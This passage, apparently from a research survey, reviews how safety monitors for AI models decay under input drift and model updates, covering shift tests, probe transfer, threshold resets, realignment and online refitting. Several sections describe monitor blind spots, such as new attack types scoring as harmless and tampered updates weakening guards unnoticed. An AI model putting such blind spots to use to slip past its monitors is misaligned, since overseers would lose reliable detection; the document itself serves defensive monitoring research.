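Neighbouring fields have longer records of detector decay. *DRIFT* (2026) used data up to 2025 to test three detectors of the computer-generated domain names that malware uses. Their miss rates rose sharply as the gap between training and test years widened, and yearly retraining helped only briefly. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) examined tools that look for malicious JavaScript packages. One tool's detection rate fell from 90% to 66%, though performance over time varied between tools.

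### Noticing decay without labels

All these miss rates needed true labels, which operators rarely have in time. The simplest substitute is a test for any change in the inputs or in the monitor's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D_w = \sup_x \left|\hat F_w(x) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|,$$

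where $\hat F_w(x)$ is the share of the latest $w$ scores that are at or below $x$, and $\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the same share in a reference sample from before deployment. If 80% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 70% of recent ones are, $D_w$ is at least 0.10. Leong set the alarm level from 50 simulated streams in which nothing changed.

The test detected 86.8% of the changes, and with a window of 100 prompts, detection took about 40 prompts on average. But most of the changes were easy to notice because they went from harmless to mainly harmful prompts. On varied production traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless the alarm level was reset on representative data.

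Like an out-of-distribution detector, a test for input change can raise alarms over harmless changes and miss harmful ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives an example of a false alarm. When the people in a census dataset changed from men to women, a model's accuracy at predicting income rose by 9.5 points, yet any test for input change would raise an alarm.

The second error affected *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guard that updates itself only when a prompt looks unlike its training data. When Sangfor's researchers tried it on six of their new threats, the update never triggered for two types of misinformation because the prompts read like ordinary text.

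*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) instead tests whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerated amount. The test is sequential, so the operator can check it after every case without raising the chance of a false alarm, but it needs true labels.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the labels with a second model that estimates from each input how large the first model's error is likely to be. Let $S(x) = 1$ if the estimate is above a chosen cut-off. On $n$ labelled cases from before deployment, $E_i^0$ is the true error, and errors above $q$ count as large. After $t$ cases in use, the statistic is

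$$L_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} S(x_k) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i^0)\,\mathbb{1}\{E_i^0 \le q\} \;-\; w_t - w_n.$$

The first term is the share of cases flagged in use, and the second is the share flagged wrongly before deployment. The margins $w_t$ and $w_n$ allow for chance, so $L_t$ is a cautious estimate of how common large errors are now. The alarm sounds when $L_t$ exceeds $U + \epsilon$, where $U$ is an upper limit on the share of large errors before deployment and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated increase.

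Suppose the second model flags 12% of cases in use and wrongly flagged 3% before deployment, and each margin is 1 point. Then $L_t$ is 12 − 3 − 1 − 1 = 7%. If 5% of the earlier cases had large errors, $U$ is 5 + 1 = 6%. With no tolerated increase, the alarm sounds because $L_t$ is greater than $U$.

If errors have not risen, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha_{\text{source}} + \alpha_{\text{prod}}$, where the operator chooses both error probabilities when setting the margins. This guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged cases don't become more common in use, an assumption the operator can't check without labels.

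For most of their experiments, Amoukou and colleagues used a more sensitive version, in which $U$ counts only the large errors that the second model flagged. The labelled terms then combine, and the rule simplifies to raising the alarm if the share of flagged cases has risen by more than $w_t + 2w_n + \epsilon$. Errors that the second model doesn't flag have no effect on the alarm.

The test detected 83% of the harmful changes among artificial changes to four datasets, and 11% of its alarms were false. It detected 48% of the harmful changes among real differences between US states and years in census data, and 2% of its alarms were false.

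Several newer methods train a critic to disagree with the deployed model on new inputs while still agreeing with it on old ones, as *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains. If the critic can disagree much more than expected, the old data no longer determine the right answers to the new inputs, and the method flags the change as harmful. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a version that needs no training data during use. This version's guarantees also depend on assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs.

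Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model, such as a language-model judge, to estimate the error rate on many unlabelled cases. They correct its bias with a few labelled cases, which avoids assumptions about the second model. If the judge finds errors in 4% of the unlabelled cases and 5% of the labelled cases, but the true rate in the labelled cases is 7%, the corrected estimate is 4% + (7% − 5%) = 6%.

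In a test on a question-answering model, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions. The average error passed the tolerated limit at step 280. A monitor that used both kinds of question raised an alarm at about step 500, and one that used only the labelled questions did so at step 530. In an image test, the error passed the limit at step 600, and the two monitors raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800, while a method with no labels never raised one. By default, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Allowing a smaller chance would mean longer delays.

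### A harmless change and a rare new attack

Suppose a guard receives 10,000 prompts a week. Ten are attacks, and it catches all of them, but it also raises false alarms on 2% of prompts. During exam season, students ask more chemistry questions, so the share of prompts that score below 0.1 falls from 80% to 70%. None of the extra questions reaches the alarm threshold. In another week, five prompts use a new type of attack, and the guard scores all five near zero.

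| | Extra chemistry questions | Five new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the guard | None | Misses 5 of 15 attacks |
| Change in the score distribution | 0.10 | At most 0.0005 |
| Test for any change (alarm above about 0.019) | False alarm | No alarm |
| Change in the true error rate | None | About 0.05 points |
| Test for harmful change | No alarm | No alarm |

The alarm level of 0.019 is the usual 5% level for comparing two samples of 10,000. The test for harmful change correctly raises no alarm over the chemistry questions, provided its error estimator doesn't flag them. But it misses the new attacks, because the estimator was trained on errors that predate them. Even with a true label for every prompt, an increase in error of 0.05 points would be hard to distinguish from chance in fewer than about 300,000 prompts, or 30 weeks of traffic. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence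 sequences* (2023) shows that such a test takes longer, on average, to detect a smaller rise in error.

A new type of attack is much easier to detect when the monitor looks only at attacks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal activations on recent attack prompts with those for each known attack method. It ranks each prompt as Bista and colleagues ranked emails, so a low $p_k$ means the prompt is unusual for method $k$. For each known method, the test averages $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts, then takes the lowest of these averages. The alarm sounds if the lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, which means that no known method explains the recent attacks.

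The test detected 46% of new methods, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that each came from one known method. Most of the missed methods resembled a known one.

However, each test stream contained only attacks, with up to 500 in a row from the new method. In the example, someone would first have to find five attacks that the guard had scored as harmless. Labelling 100 random prompts a week would have only a 5% chance of including any of them. Active monitoring could identify a single prompt if the prompt drew a harmful answer and the moderation tool recognised the harm.

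## How monitors decay when the monitored model is updated

A guard can fail when a developer updates the model it monitors, even if users keep sending the same prompts. The new model may fail in different situations, which makes the failure map outdated. It may also represent the same situations with different activations, which can break a probe that reads them.

A guard that reads only text does not depend on the model's internal representations, which is why *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* describes text guards as easier to reuse across models. A prompt classifier gives a prompt the same score whichever model will answer it, but the prompts it misses may do more harm if the new model answers requests that the old one refused. A response classifier is more affected by an update, because the new model writes different answers and some may not resemble the classifier's training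 data.

Some text guards classify embeddings computed by a second model, so replacing that model can break them much as an update breaks a probe. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* simulates this by adding noise that shifts the embeddings by an angle of about one degree. A safety classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. However, real updates are gentler than this artificial noise in some ways.

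A probe can also keep working while the model's behaviour changes. *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression*, an anonymous 2026 paper cited by Shire and Kim, found that a probe's AUROC for harmful requests can hold up after compression, but that this doesn't guarantee the compressed model still refuses those requests.

### How much of a failure map survives

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a case a *negative flip* if the old model got it right and the new model gets it wrong. For $N$ test cases with correct answers $y_i$, the negative flip rate is

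$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\text{new}} \ne y_i\}.$$

A small gain in accuracy can hide large changes in which prompts fail. Suppose the old model fails on 1,000 of 10,000 test prompts and the new one fails on 800, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If the new model fixed 600 of the old failures and introduced 400 new ones, the negative flip rate is 4%. The old failure map is then missing half of the new model's failures, and 60% of its entries are obsolete.

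*MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates of more than 60% in some language model updates, with more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Summarisation tasks produced many of these flips, partly because they are scored on a continuous scale, so a small change in wording can lower the score.

A developer can't easily predict which cases a model will start to fail after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines six updates of open models over about two years of releases. The new failures were not simply the cases that were hardest for the old model or where its confidence was lowest. Other signals helped predict them, but the best signal depended on the task.

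These counts come from ordinary tasks such as answering questions. For safety failures, even total rates show that a map can become obsolete quickly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) followed the open model OLMo 3 through its training stages. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of prompts and the final instruction-following version to 3.9%, so at least 90% of the base model's failures had disappeared. On another benchmark, a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics had an unsafe rate of 39.2%, up from 35.4%, so at least 3.8% of the prompts had become new failures. The true share could be much higher, because prompts that became safe would offset new failures in the total.

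Safety did not improve at every stage. In both main branches of OLMo 3, preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people rated higher, raised the unsafe rate. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) likewise found that robustness sometimes rose and sometimes fell between successive versions of Anthropic's models, and that the weak points shifted from one kind of request to another.

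Infrequent testing can miss such reversals. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared how often code from language models works with how often it is also secure. For three model families, the gap between the two widened in middle versions and narrowed again by the newest version. Comparing only the first and newest versions would have suggested steady progress.

A new version therefore needs a new search, although the developer may not have to start from scratch. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) reused knowledge from earlier searches about where to look, and found failures of the next system with less effort in simple grid worlds and driving simulations.

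### Frozen probes after quantization and fine-tuning

Google already runs probes on Gemini, but outside researchers have to study updates on open models whose activations they can read. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan trained linear probes on two such models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes covered four tasks:

- recognising harmful prompts
- recognising high-stakes situations
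- recognising personal information
- telling truly unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe, which Duan calls refusal-compliance

Duan then froze the probes and applied twelve updates to the models. Five were forms of *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven used *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the originals unchanged. Three of the LoRA updates kept the addition separate, three merged the same additions into the weights, and one, called QLoRA, trained the addition on a quantized model. With six layers and five probes per layer, this gave 2,520 completed tests, or "cells".

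| Update | Cells | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization is meant to preserve the original model's outputs while using lower-precision arithmetic, so it is unlikely to rearrange the activations much. Fine-tuning is not constrained to preserve those outputs. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) supports the result for quantization, reporting that storing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 8 or 4 bits changed the separation between classes of activations by at most 4.4%.

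There is less evidence about fine-tuning than the number of cells suggests. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight fine-tuned models, four for each original, and many cells differ only in the layer or the sample of training prompts. Merging an addition changes almost nothing, as the table shows. But three repeats of one safety fine-tune gave similar results, so a single unlucky training run doesn't explain the drops.

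The task mattered as much as the update. Across all twelve updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57.1% of cells for personal information, 35.9% for harmful prompts, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. These figures understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of the cells for each task involve quantization, which rarely lowered AUROC that much. For personal information, the published counts imply that 82% to 86% of fine-tuning cells had a drop of at least 0.05.

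This may be partly because some of the fine-tunes taught the models to remove personal information from text, which would change what that probe reads. But training the models to refuse did little damage to the refusal-compliance probe, so retraining a behaviour does not always break the probe for it.

### Recovering the signal

Duan also trained new probes on the updated activations. Across 42 cells, the new probes regained a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost. For example, if an update lowered a frozen probe's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80, a new probe with the median recovery would reach about 0.898. The updated model still separated the two kinds of prompt, but along a different direction.

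A linear probe responds only to differences along the direction of its weights. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed, with means two standard deviations apart. With a separation of $d$ standard deviations, AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $d = 2$ this is 0.92. Now an update rotates the direction that separates the two groups by 53°. The frozen probe picks up only $\cos 53° = 0.6$ of the separation, so $d$ falls to 1.2 and AUROC to 0.80. A new probe trained along the rotated direction would again reach 0.92.

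Training a new probe needs labelled prompts. *Realignment* avoids this by translating the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and store both sets of activations.
2. Fit a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation as closely as possible to the old activation for the same prompt.
3. In use, multiply each new activation by $A$ before passing it to the frozen probe.

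No labels are necessary because the pairing shows where each prompt has moved. In the rotation example, $A$ simply turns everything back by 53°.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard for repair was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC, but the actual recovery was much better. For personal information, the frozen probe had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought AUROC back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to wrongly matched prompts made the probes worse, which confirms that the repair depended on matching the prompts correctly.

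Realignment was less successful in another study. According to Shire and Kim, the anonymous 2026 paper *Fighting the Drift* tested frozen probes on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B as the models went through post-training. Most of the drop in probe performance appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage. Realignment recovered much of it, but sometimes did worse than retraining the probe, and sometimes worse than no repair. The effects of a small LoRA update may be easier to reverse than those of full post-training.

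### When false alarms rise but the ranking holds

Restoring a guard takes more than recovering its AUROC. Suppose a guard's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts and catches 75% of harmful ones.

If an update raises every score by 1, the order of the prompts doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.983. But a harmless prompt that used to score 1.33 now reaches the threshold, so the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 9%. Recall also rises, to 95%. If the update instead lowers every score by 1, AUROC is still 0.983 and false positives almost vanish, but the guard catches only 37% of harmful prompts.

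Shire and Kim's frozen probes showed this pattern. The researchers set each threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on the older of two public models. The table shows six of their 18 comparisons.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
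| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| OLMo 2 7B, preference training | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The first row is the case where false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier is slightly higher than the ratio of those two rates because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, about one alarm in 26 would be real before the update and one in 190 afterwards. The failure in the last row is more dangerous because the guard lost half of its recall, and an operator would have noticed only that it raised fewer alarms.

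The comparisons fall into two groups of nine. The first group mostly covers changes from base models to their instruction-tuned versions, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons. The second group covers later releases and individual post-training steps, and the rate doubled in two comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

Shire and Kim caution that the two groups differ in more than the step from base to instruction-tuned model, so that step may not cause most of the damage. They gave every model in the first group plain text, while the instruction-tuned models in the second received prompts in their usual chat format. They also chose the second group by a rule fixed in advance but had no written rule for choosing the first. In three of the second group's comparisons, the prompt format changed along with the model, and these include both cases where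 the rate doubled.

Other evidence does point to the first step. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the directions of probes that detect whether a model recognises a test. The directions were almost identical among three post-trained versions of OLMo, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Between the base model and those versions, the similarity was only 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Shire and Kim also describe *The Base Case*, an anonymous paper from October 2026, which set thresholds for 5% false positives on two other models. Rankings held but the thresholds drifted, though they drifted less when the updated model had already been through post-training.

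How much a monitor decays also depends on the content of the training. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model, safety training moved the false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as general instruction training did. The damage was greatest after only 25 training steps, so even a short update can do harm. Shire and Kim suspect that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful.

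The drop in ranking performance also differed between the studies. AUROC fell by a median of about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's LoRA runs, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. One possible reason is that Duan trained each probe on at most about 600 prompts and read only the last token, at six fixed layers. Shire and Kim used 3,200 prompts, averaged over tokens and picked the best-performing layer. At other layers, their AUROC fell by as much as 0.106. The models and tasks differed too, and no experiment has yet separated these causes.

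### Probes on distilled models

*Distillation* means fine-tuning a model on text written by a stronger one, and developers often use it to make small reasoning models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to a distilled version and an instruction-tuned version of each. The training set had 450 prompts, in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words.

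On held-out prompts of this kind, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. The angle poorly predicted the probe's accuracy. For the distilled models, a frozen probe kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted by the formula above. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

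Unrelated directions, such as one that tracks whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so distillation doesn't seem to affect the model's representation of harm in particular.

Again, the threshold transferred less well than the ranking. At the probes' default threshold, 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous triggered an alarm on the base models, compared with 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Tsatsos never tuned that threshold for a particular false-positive rate, so these figures are better evidence of the size of the change than of how a probe with a carefully set threshold would perform.

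*Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, offers a possible explanation of the pattern. It reports that the features a base model uses stay relevant after fine-tuning, but the distribution of their activations changes. A probe that combines such features could still rank prompts well while its scores move up or down. Retrained probes can even improve. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for true and false statements made fewer errors on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model.

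### Checking and resetting the threshold without labels

The developer set the original threshold on harmless prompts. If it kept them, it can run them through the new model and see what the false-positive rate has become, with no new labels. Shire and Kim estimate the change from the mean and standard deviation of those prompts' scores, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. With threshold $T$, the estimated ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one is

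$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}.$$

In the worked example, the rate goes from 1% to about 9%, so $G$ is about 9. The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The standard deviation matters because updates also stretch or compress the scores. The shift in the mean alone predicted the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of the 63 cases from the second group. Using the standard deviation as well raised this to 90.5%.

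Shire and Kim scored several checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group. A change counts as harmful here if the false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved.

| Check | Harmful changes detected | Other updates correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, $G$ | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
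| Test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The direct count is simpler than the estimate and worked about as well. The test for any change, which uses the same statistic as Leong's test for changing inputs, raised an alarm on nearly half of the updates that didn't need one.

To reset the threshold, the developer scores 1,000 of the same stored prompts on the new model and picks the score that only 1% reach, which is 3.33 in the worked example. In the first group's nine comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

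Recall doesn't necessarily return to its old level. After the large Mistral update, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% on the old model. The 79.1% in the table required a 15% false-positive rate.

The stored prompts must also resemble the harmless prompts that the guard will receive, because *The Base Case* found that resetting the threshold on a different population left the false-positive rate off target. Live traffic can be a poor substitute because it contains some attacks. One method sets the threshold so that the guard flags the same share of traffic after the update as before. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic at the same time as the update, this method raised the threshold so far that recall fell to between 20% and 32%.

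Another repair recomputes each activation's average and spread from live traffic. The probe's original averages came from a half-harmful training set, but live traffic is nearly all harmless, so centring on its average shifts ordinary prompts towards the harmful side. This repair left false positives at 5 to 24 times their target, worse than doing nothing in eight of nine comparisons. The same method mostly worked with a balanced set of prompts.

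All these checks and repairs assume that no one has tampered with the data. Someone who can alter the update or the stored prompts can weaken the guard without triggering the label-free checks.

Resetting a monitor's threshold controls false alarms, but it doesn't correct the probabilities the monitor reports. Suppose a probe estimates the probability that the model's answer is wrong, and an update halves the model's error rate without changing the distribution of the probe's scores. The probe's estimates are now about twice as high as they should be, and this can't be detected from the unlabelled scores. *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, an anonymous paper on this kind of probe that Shire and Kim describe, shows that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be right for every update.

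### Why realignment can leave the alarm rate wrong

Shire and Kim also tested realignment on 27 updates: nine comparisons from each group and nine of their own fine-tunes. AUROC held up in every case, as it had without any repair. But when they fitted the map with ridge regression, a standard method that favours small coefficients, the false-positive rate at the old threshold missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. When they allowed only rotations and reflections, it missed by that much in 13.

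The map minimises the average error over all prompts, but the false-positive rate depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. An error that affects all scores alike preserves their ranking but can change how many exceed a fixed threshold. If realignment restored the correct order but left every score 15% too small, the old threshold of 2.33 would correspond to 2.74 on the original scale. The false-positive rate would be about 0.3% instead of 1%, and the guard would miss more attacks.

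Ridge regression tends to shrink its predictions, so this is a plausible cause, but Shire and Kim's tests of it gave mixed results. Whatever the cause, the result doesn't contradict Duan's 111 repairs, because Duan judged them by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A developer who realigns a probe still has to measure its false-positive rate and probably reset its threshold.

### Probes that read distances to shared examples

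Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, try to make the probe less dependent on one model's coordinates from the start. They choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new input by its angles to them:

$$r(x) = \big[\angle(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \ldots,\ \angle(h(x), h(a_k))\big].$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activations from all layers joined into one vector, and $a_1, \ldots, a_k$ are the anchors. The probe takes these $k$ angles as input instead of the activations themselves.

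Suppose an input points at 10° and two anchors point at 0° and 90°. The probe measures the angle between the input and each anchor, which gives 10° and 80°. If an update rotates everything by 30°, the input moves to 40° and the anchors to 30° and 120°, so the measured angles do not change. An update that moves some prompts more than others would change these angles.

After an update, the developer only has to run the anchors through the new model, without labels. The method also works between models of different sizes, because the number of angles depends only on the number of anchors.

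Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests and report that anchored probes degraded less than standard ones after both fine-tuning and quantization. Shire and Kim quote Bakker and Louizos's figures for the standard probes, whose AUROC fell by 5.1 to 9.7 points on average after LoRA.

Moving a probe to an unrelated model is a harder test. The task was to predict whether another guard, Llama-Guard-3, would classify the model's answer as unsafe. On one set of prompts, an anchored probe had an AUROC of 94.9% on the model it was trained on and 86.4% on a different one. On a second set, the AUROCs were 87.5% and 83.6%. Standard probes moved between two models with equally long activation vectors performed at chance, so matching dimensions alone would not have been enough. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate, which is closer to how an operator would use the probe,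 fell more than AUROC did.

Probes sometimes failed to transfer between models. A probe trained on other models to predict whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct scored 52.4% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, barely above chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 78.5%, so the information was present, but the transferred probe did not detect it. On trivia questions, transferred probes scored above 94% on the same model.

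## Updating a monitor from outcomes and newly found failures

Resetting a threshold or realigning a probe can restore a monitor's earlier abilities after an update, but it adds no information about new failures. That information keeps arriving during deployment, since every robot task ends in success or failure, and users and security teams keep reporting jailbreaks. Developers can use these results to update the monitor, but which results they receive depends partly on the monitor's own alarms and sometimes on attackers.

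### Refitting the last layer after each robot episode

Jadhav and colleagues built a monitor for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their method, Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF), starts from an ordinary offline monitor. A small network takes the robot model's activations as input and outputs a risk score each time the model generates its next movements. The alarm sounds when the highest score so far in the episode exceeds a threshold. In the simulated tests, the researchers trained the network on 140 episodes under normal conditions and used 60 more to set the threshold.

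After deployment, the network's hidden layers stay fixed and only the last layer changes. This layer is a list of 130 weights, $\theta$. At decision $c$ it receives 130 numbers, $z_c$, which are a constant, 128 features from the hidden layers and the share of the time limit used so far. The risk score is $\theta^\top z_c$. After episode $e$, SFF switches to the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{e} \rho^{\,e-k} E_k(\theta) + a\,\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2 + \delta\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad \text{where } E_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{c \text{ in episode } k} \left(y_k - \theta^\top z_c\right)^2.$$

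$y_k$ is 1 if episode $k$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, so minimising the average squared error $E_k$ pulls every score in an episode towards that episode's outcome. Dividing by $n_k$, the number of decisions in the episode, counts all episodes equally. Otherwise failed episodes would dominate because they run longer. The discount $\rho$ makes old episodes count less, and $\delta$ is a small penalty on large weights.

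The term with $a$ pulls the weights towards their original values, $\bar\theta$. Suppose there is only one weight, its input is always 1, and the discount and small penalty have no effect. The solution is then

$$\theta = \frac{\text{failures} + a\bar\theta}{\text{episodes} + a}.$$

With $a = 10$, the original weight counts as much as ten episodes, so a few unlucky episodes can't override the offline training. If the original weight was 0.2 and six of the first ten episodes fail, the new weight is 8/20, or 0.4. If failures continue at that rate, the weight reaches 0.56 after 90 episodes in total.

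The discount hardly matters in practice. Jadhav and colleagues used $\rho = 0.999$, so an episode loses half its weight only after about 690 more episodes. Removing the discount changed AUROC by at most 0.004, so the benefit comes from accumulating outcomes.

The adaptive rule for false alarms updates the alarm threshold only after successful episodes, because an alarm can be false only in those. When the researchers updated the threshold after every episode in one set of tasks, the share of failures flagged fell from 94% to 29%. Updating after every episode counts correct alarms as errors too, so the threshold rises until only about a tenth of all episodes trigger an alarm.

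### Results in simulation and on recorded robot runs

The simulated robot used SmolVLA, a small open model, for household tasks such as moving kitchen objects. Every 60 episodes, without notice, the light dimmed, objects changed colour, the camera moved or the gripper wore out. The researchers compared failures only with successes at the same task, and only up to the time of the shortest success. Failed episodes ran until the time limit, so without this cut-off, elapsed time alone would appear to detect failures very well.

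The table shows AUROC in episodes 21 to 60 after each change. The "novelty" monitor uses no failure labels and measures how far the activations are from those in past successes.

| Test suite | Frozen | Reset when drift is detected | Novelty | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 (main test) | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.736 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.805 | 0.748 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.802 |
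| Spatial, new starting conditions | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.756 | 0.752 |
| Spatial, researchers' own fine-tuned model | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.629 | 0.656 |

SFF ranked failures better than the frozen monitor on four of the five suites, by 0.02 to 0.05. The main test passed the criterion that Jadhav and colleagues set in advance, but only narrowly, since the 95% interval for the gain runs from just below zero to 0.063. Three of the suites share the same tasks, so they are not really independent confirmations.

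Resetting the monitor by retraining it on recent episodes did worse on every suite than leaving it frozen. In an exploratory check, returning SFF's own weights to their original values at the exact moment of each change lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.09. What the monitor had learned under earlier conditions was evidently still useful.

For the second test, Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four models on real robot arms. They trained each monitor on ten runs of one task and used five more to set its threshold. Later in the replay, they switched to recordings of another task or another version of the model. Every task had its own fine-tuned model, so after a switch the frozen monitor received activations from a network it had never been trained on.

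After the switch, the frozen monitor's average AUROC was 0.536, while SFF's was 0.656. A monitor fully reset at the exact time of the switch reached 0.613, and one retrained on all past runs after every 20 runs reached 0.625. The researchers had specified the comparison with the frozen monitor in advance for three of the four models, and SFF scored higher on all three, by 0.064 to 0.150. The fourth model's figure, the averages and the comparisons with resetting and retraining are exploratory.

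An AUROC of 0.656 is still weak. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold with a 10% false alarm rate would catch about 24% of failures, compared with 12% for the frozen monitor. SFF also needs time to improve. It did no better than the frozen monitor in the first ten runs after a switch, but scored 0.71 against 0.51 in runs 21 to 30. On the original task, where nothing had changed, updating did some harm, with SFF averaging 0.56 and the frozen monitor 0.62.

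The false-alarm rate in simulation stayed at 8% to 9% overall, close to the 10% target. When the light and the objects changed together, the rate rose to between 19% and 37%, worse than the frozen monitor's 14% to 28%. In some suites, more than three quarters of episodes failed under those conditions, which left only about 13 successes in a block of 60 to correct the threshold. The real runs don't give a useful false-alarm rate, because five calibration runs are too few to set a 10% threshold.

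### When an alarm hides the outcome

In these tests the alarms never stopped the robot, so every episode had an outcome. A monitor that acts on its alarms leaves some outcomes unknown. If it halts a robot arm before the arm lifts a cup, nobody learns whether the arm would have dropped the cup.

Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a court can't observe whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine called verification bias, where estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong because doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients.

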